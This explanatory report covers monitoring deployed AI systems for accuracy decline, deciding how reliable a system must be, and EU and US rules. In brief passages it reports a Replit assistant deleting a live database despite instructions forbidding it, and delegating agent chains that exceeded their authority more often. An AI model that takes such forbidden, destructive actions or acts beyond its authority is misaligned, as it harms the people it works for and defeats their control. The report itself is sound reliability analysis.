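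The size of the bet determines which declines the tester can find. ZayxShawn used a fraction of 0.5, which raises an alarm after only eight losses in a row. But if 55% of flips are losses, as in the earlier example of a 1-point fall, a bet that large tends to shrink the stake. A fraction of 0.1 suits this case, with the stake typically reaching 20 after about 600 flips, or 6,000 questions.

This kind of test is better suited to judging a particular release than to watching a service for years, because the stake gradually shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 flips without a decline, the stake would typically be below 0.01, and a 1-point fall that started then would take about 1,600 flips to detect instead of 600. CUSUM avoids this because its total can't go below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm.

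ZayxShawn's 5% limit also applies to each proposed change separately, so a company that tests a hundred harmless updates should expect up to five false alarms. Balachandran's method limits the total by giving each successive update a smaller share of one error budget. If each share is inversely proportional to the square of the update's number, the shares never add up to more than the budget. Later updates therefore require somewhat more evidence.

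### Cheap tests for any change

Thousands of questions a week are too many for some companies, especially those that use another company's model and only want to know whether it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the model the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some providers also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares their averages over many requests from two periods. Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

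On 290 deliberately modified copies of five small models, this log-probability method detected changes slightly better than a 100-question algebra test (average AUROC 0.915 versus 0.878). At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra test.

The researchers then checked 189 real services from ten providers every hour over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. They couldn't confirm the changes. Of the providers they asked, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

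For these services, the researchers compared each day's log probabilities with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if the difference was unusually large by recent standards. Like a release check against the last version, this could miss a change that happened in small steps. Keeping the first set of log probabilities and comparing later ones with it would be a better way to look for gradual decline.

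Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, offer a method for the others. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place:

1. The tester sends many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. The model gives the same first token every time for most prompts, but for a few it switches between two or more.
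2. The tester keeps five of these prompts and sends each 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. At each later check, the tester sends each prompt three times and compares the results with that record. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which one of the tokens stops appearing.

Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 services they examined. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. For one of these, the provider's public notes confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

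Both methods can detect a change but can't show whether it is harmful. An alarm could mean that the model was damaged, that it improved or that the hardware changed. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) makes a similar point about retrieval, where a monitor can react to a shift in search scores even when the search misses no more documents than before. The methods can also miss harmful changes outside the model, such as the bug in Claude Code that discarded earlier reasoning. They are best used to trigger a paired test, which can show whether accuracy has changed and in which direction.

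### When correct answers are late or missing

A paired test needs correct answers, which may take a long time to arrive. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for cancer, evaluated against diagnoses made over the next 30 months. A company that updated such a test monthly could release thirty versions before it had complete results for the first. Some patients never get a definite diagnosis, doctors may define the disease differently, and the test result itself can affect what doctors look for.

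A company can instead pay experts to judge a sample. To compare two versions of a system, the experts need to judge only the cases where the versions disagree, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong. In Balachandran's experiments, mostly with classifiers, this took a median of 327 expert labels, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled every sampled case.

Sometimes two versions can be compared without labels. If they disagree on fewer than 0.5% of cases, their accuracy can't differ by more than 0.5 percentage points. In the same experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed this check. But *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) notes that a useful update is supposed to change decisions, so it will usually fail the check and need labels. The guarantee also doesn't cover free text, where two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, so the company first has to decide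 which differences count, as in the audit of answer churn.

Comparing versions can't reveal a decline that affects all of them. If a lender never changes its model, the model's predictions will still match the reference version's, even if a recession makes both less accurate. To detect that decline, the lender needs outcomes from recent applicants, even if they arrive late. It can then apply CUSUM to the gap between actual and predicted defaults.

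Indirect signals are available immediately, but they can mislead about whether accuracy is rising or falling. In Şenol's long conversations, replies grew more alike as accuracy fell. Even an alarm triggered by either a rise or a fall in similarity would not have shown whether the answers were improving. A company should use an indirect signal only after checking against labelled cases that it tracks accuracy.

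Another AI model can judge the answers, provided that people correct its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues combine an AI judge's verdicts on every question with human labels on a few, and stop when they can conclude that an update is better, worse or within the tolerance. They make a case more likely to get a human label the further its true result could fall below the judge's prediction, even if the judge is confident. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right when only the old one is, that single error changes the estimate a lot. A valid test has to allow for such errors, so it needs far more labels if people mainly check the cases about which the judge is unsure and hardly ever check its confident verdicts. Their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two sets of real questions.

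User complaints are useful for finding faults but not for measuring accuracy. Suppose an update makes 500 right answers wrong and 500 wrong answers right, and users report one in ten of the new errors. Experts who look only at the complaints will find 50 new errors and no improvements, although accuracy hasn't changed. Balachandran warns that his guarantee fails if the outcome of a case affects whether it gets a label. A complaint can justify starting a test, but the test needs a random sample.

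### Watching many groups

A decline may affect only one topic or group of users. But if the company tests 50 topics separately every week at the 5% significance level, and performance hasn't changed on any of them, it will still get two or three false alarms a week on average, and staff will probably start to ignore them.

Balachandran uses a Bonferroni correction, which gives each of 50 topics a false-alarm limit of 0.1%. The stake in the betting test then has to reach 1,000 instead of 20, which takes about 2.3 times as many flips. The larger problem is that each topic has few cases. If a topic gets 200 of 10,000 weekly questions, a 1-point fall would take more than a year to detect. A 10-point fall would take less than two weeks if 20% of results flipped and three-quarters of the flips were losses. Monitoring by topic is therefore good for finding large local failures, but small declines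 can be detected only in the pooled results.

Kübler and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with several benchmarks. Pooling all the flips worked best when every benchmark declined a little, and looking for the largest standardised fall worked best when only one did. They recommend using both, along with a third test that combines the p-values.

Requiring proof that no group has become worse can also block every update. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), none of the proposed models passed such a check, even after further training that raised average accuracy, so the old model stayed in place. A company may do better to require strong evidence about overall accuracy and a few critical groups before release, and to monitor the remaining groups for large drops in accuracy afterwards.

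### A workable scheme

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend evaluating AI systems continuously and investigating when results start to get worse, instead of relying on one check before release. A company could do this for its assistant as follows:

1. It keeps the original version and the best version since as references, along with their instructions, settings and grading rules. If the provider is going to withdraw an old model, the company saves its answers to a large set of questions first.
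2. Before each release, it runs a paired test against both references and applies the 0.5-point tolerance to the total loss since each of them.
3. Every hour or day, it checks whether the underlying model has changed, using the original record for comparison. An alarm leads to a paired test.
4. Every week, it has the current version and a reference answer the same random sample of new requests. Experts who don't know which version wrote which answer judge the disagreements, and the company adds the result to a CUSUM total.
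5. Every month, experts also check a random sample of all answers, including those on which the versions agree. This can reveal outdated documents and other faults that the versions share.
6. It monitors a short list of important topics, chosen in advance, with stricter limits for an alarm.
7. After any alarm or cluster of complaints, it repeats the comparison on new requests. If the decline is real, it returns to the reference version while engineers look for the cause.

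The weekly comparison is the most expensive part. With 4,000 requests and a flip rate of 10%, the experts have at least 400 disagreements to judge. A company that can afford only a quarter of that could use 1,000 requests and double both k and h. It would then detect a lasting fall of 1 point, rather than 0.5, in about eight weeks on average.

Either version of the scheme would detect early the decline described at the start of this section. Suppose the assistant loses 0.4 points with each release, and the company releases a new version every four weeks. If the weekly measurements were exact, the CUSUM total would cross the threshold in week 7 with the larger sample, after a loss of 0.8 points, and reach it in week 12 with the smaller sample, after a loss of 1.2 points.

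## When is good enough acceptable, and how reliable must a system be?

A company that monitors its assistant can detect a one-point drop in accuracy. Whether the drop matters depends on how much harm the errors cause and what people would use instead.

Many errors do little harm. An employee who asks for a form and gets the wrong link notices immediately and asks again. When mistakes are this easy to see and reverse, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% may not be worth the money. An imperfect system may also be better than the alternative. In one hiring experiment, professional recruiters working alone judged about 72% of applicants correctly, while an algorithm judged about 85% correctly. A firm that waited for the algorithm to reach 99% would make more mistakes in the meantime. Sometimes there is no alternative, as when an employee has an urgent question at night and the personnel office is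 closed.

A system that makes fewer errors overall than the people it replaces may still make more errors for one group of applicants.

### The price of an error

Suppose a wrong decision costs a company $500 and a perfect review costs $5. If p is the probability that a decision is wrong, skipping the review pays when:

p × cost of an error < cost of a review

In this example, the error rate p must be below 1%. At 90% accuracy, errors would cost an average of $50 per decision, ten times the cost of reviewing a decision.

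| Cost of an error | Highest error probability at which skipping a $5 review pays |
|---|---|
| $20 | 25% |
| $500 | 1% |
| $50,000 | 0.01% |
| $5,000,000 | 0.0001% |

If each error costs $20, 90% accuracy is good enough without review. If each error costs $50,000, the company would need evidence of 99.99% accuracy to skip review, which takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Reviewing every decision may cost less than running those trials.

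The rule works best when applied to each kind of case separately. Suppose 2% of decisions have a 20% chance of being wrong and the rest have a 0.1% chance, for an average of about 0.5%. Skipping review would lose an average of $2.49 per decision, while reviewing everything would cost $5. Reviewing only the risky 2% would bring the total down to $0.59 per decision, but the company has to be able to recognise those cases by their topic or by a confidence score that separates them well from the rest.

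Rare, very costly errors can reverse the answer. Suppose the system is wrong 0.5% of the time, and 999 errors in 1,000 cost $500 but the other costs $2 million. The average error then costs about $2,500, which lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.2%. The company should now review every decision, because errors would otherwise cost an average of $12.50 per decision. It would probably conclude the opposite from its own records, because the $2 million error happens only once in 200,000 decisions on average. A trial of 10,000 decisions has a 95% chance of not including one.

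*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites one such error, in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The formula treats one loss of $2 million as no worse than 4,000 losses of $500, so a company that could be bankrupted by a single loss should set a stricter standard than the formula does.

The formula also depends on whose costs it includes. Pan and colleagues mention the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. An airline that counted only its own losses would ignore what such mistakes cost passengers, and so would tolerate too many of them.

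### Can a human reviewer make up the difference?

A common argument is that moderate reliability is enough if a person checks the output. But reviewers miss some errors and overrule some right answers. If a reviewer corrects a share r of wrong answers and spoils a share w of right ones, then:

final error rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

To raise a system's accuracy from 90% to 99%, a reviewer who never changes a right answer to a wrong one must correct 90% of the system's errors. If the reviewer makes 1% of the right answers wrong, they must correct 99% of the errors.

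Better AI may also make the reviewer less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, models a reviewer who gains 1 from a correct decision and can guarantee that the decision is correct by making an effort that costs C. The reviewer checks a case only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C. This is the company's rule applied to the reviewer's own costs.

Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI has a 15% chance of error on every case, the reviewer checks everything and the final error rate is zero. If the AI's chance of error falls to 8%, the reviewer checks nothing and the final error rate is 8%. The difference is this stark because the model assumes that the reviewer's effort always produces the right answer.

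Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 job applications for a software post. They had to pick out applicants with strong mathematical ability, and an international skills survey supplied the applicants' true scores. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an algorithm that was about 75% accurate, one about 85% accurate, or the true answers presented as AI recommendations. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, practised with it first, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results below cover the last 32 applications and adjust for recruiters' characteristics.

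| AI assistance | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| True answers | 84.8% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in accuracy is much weaker. The two groups' accuracy differed by only one percentage point (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker algorithm scored 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results clear and striking,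 but only the time result fits that description.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the same figures differently. The better algorithm alone would have been right about 85% of the time, so the recruiters lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. Even if they corrected none of its errors, they must have overruled at least an eighth of its correct recommendations. Recruiters who received the true answers rejected about 15% of them, although they were told the recommendations were correct more than 99% of the time. On this reading, the recruiters were too ready to intervene, and Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

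Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described one algorithm as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the wording may have influenced the recruiters more than the percentages did.

Errors become easier to miss as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI output behaved the same way, a system that was wrong half the time would leave 3.5 errors per 100 cases after review, while one that was wrong 1% of the time would leave 0.3. The more accurate system would still leave fewer errors, but each review of its output would catch fewer on average. The company's threshold also rises if a reviewer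 catches only 70% of errors, because the $5 review then saves money only when the error probability is above about 1.4%.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If using AI did weaken doctors' skills, hospitals that rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes are gradually weakening that safeguard.

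Results were more favourable to human review in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025). In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system scored the scans, and usually one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. The radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Cancer is rare in screening, so people can still review effectively when errors are rare. The AI directed extra attention to the scans most likely to need it, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters got a recommendation on every application.

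A company can rely on human review only if it measures how well its reviewers perform. It can mix known errors into their work and count how many they catch and how many correct answers they reject. The added errors also make errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. The HBS AI Institute suggests showing reviewers when the AI's answer to a borderline case is uncertain, or getting them to engage with the case before they see the AI's recommendation.

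### Retries, votes and independent checks

A company can also make a system more reliable by using more computing. The simplest way is to check each answer and try again if it fails. If the checking program accepts every right answer and rejects 90% of wrong ones, Random would give a wrong answer 1.1% of the time instead of 10%, and would need an average of 1.1 attempts.

Retries don't help Fixed with parental leave, because every attempt is wrong and each one gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the checker's mistakes are independent, it has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong answers. The company should limit retries and then pass the question to a person. For an agent, the company also has to make sure that repeating an action is safe. If a payment went through but the confirmation timed out, a retry could pay the bill twice.

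Voting doesn't need a checker. If three systems each answer a yes-or-no question with 90% accuracy, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

A majority vote among three systems that are each 90% accurate raises accuracy to 97.2% if their errors are independent. Three copies of Fixed would stay at 90%, because they would all fail on the same questions. Voting can even lower accuracy on hard questions. If each system has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority has a 35% chance.

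Real systems probably fall between full independence and identical failures. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Models from different companies may share some failures too, if they learned from the same text. In the table, each system is still 90% accurate, but all three always fail together on some questions and fail independently on the rest.

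| Questions on which all three always fail | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.2% |
| 2% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 94.2% |
| 8% | 91.9% |
| 10% | 90.0% |

With shared failures on 5% of questions, even a thousand voters couldn't get above 95%.

Shared failures do most damage when a company accepts unanimous verdicts without review. Suppose it sends only split votes to the perfect $5 reviewer, and each error again costs $500. If the three systems fail independently, 27% of decisions go to the reviewer and one in a thousand is unanimously wrong. The average cost is $1.85 per decision, well below the $5 for reviewing everything. If the systems share failures on 5% of decisions, the average cost is about $26, because nobody reviews the wrong answers they agree on. Before relying on a vote, the company should run the systems on the same labelled cases and count how often they are all wrong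 together.

A check is more useful when it brings in new information. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a chain of agents with no new outside information can't outperform an ideal decision-maker with the same information. A second model that rereads the same outdated leave policy may approve the wrong answer. A program that compares the answer with the personnel system's current records could catch the error. Likewise, running code can expose a fault that several models missed when they read it.

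Adding agents can also create new failures. In some of the hierarchies that Pan and colleagues describe, longer chains of delegation completed more tasks but exceeded their authority more often. A company that measured only completed tasks would have counted this as an improvement.

### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Engineers in older industries set failure targets by how much harm a failure could do. For large aircraft, US aviation guidance allows a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. The design must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. Each step up in severity makes the target 100 times stricter. Similarly, the more harmful an error would be, the less likely it must be before a review can be skipped.

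IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, the levels set targets for the probability of a dangerous failure each time it has to act. For equipment that works more often or continuously, they set targets for the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

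| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but that is the lower end of the SIL 4 band. A system qualifies on this measure if its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000.

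These figures are not directly comparable with accuracy. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time would just miss SIL 1 if every wrong answer were dangerous, but hardly any wrong answers about company rules are dangerous. It also matters whether failures are measured per request or per hour. An agent that handles 100 requests an hour and fails dangerously on one in 100,000 has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour, which is 100 times the hourly limit for SIL 1.

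The numerical targets apply mainly to hardware, whose parts wear out or fail at rates that engineers can estimate. For software, the aviation and industrial standards instead require stricter methods of design, review and testing as the possible harm increases. Testing alone can't demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. These methods also generally assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and nobody can trace requirements to the billions of learned numbers in a language model. Designers can instead put a simpler, separately tested system, such as a fixed limit on the payments an agent can make, between the model and any serious harm.

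### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy they used. The article sets no minimum figure, and the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose.

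The second provision covers monitoring after release. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the European Commission's text of the amended law, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15. The effort may be proportionate to the risk. To detect many of the declines described earlier, a provider would need data from the organisations that use its system, and Article 72 provides for some of the data to come from them.

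Neither provision has much practical effect in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates that matter here:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act began to apply |
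| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they are older |

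Article 72 of the EU AI Act has not been postponed, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that general application began in August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. Until they apply, providers have no class of high-risk systems to monitor under Article 72.

Other parts of the Act do apply in December 2026, including bans on practices such as social scoring, documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). None of these sets a required accuracy for a hiring or lending system. Legal 500 also notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

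A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit model from early 2027 while its accuracy fell every year, because a loss of accuracy alone is not a change in design. Updating the model to restore its accuracy, however, might bring it under Article 15.

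### What US regulators require of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This makes it easier to retrain an outdated model, but a poorly designed plan could permit the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

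The FDA's guidance of December 2024 explains what these plans should contain, and a draft from January 2025 recommends monitoring performance after release, but neither is binding. Manufacturers are legally required to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them if they recurred, usually within 30 days. But those reports depend on someone noticing a particular event, and no single missed tumour would reveal that a scanner's software had started to miss 12% of tumours instead of 10%.
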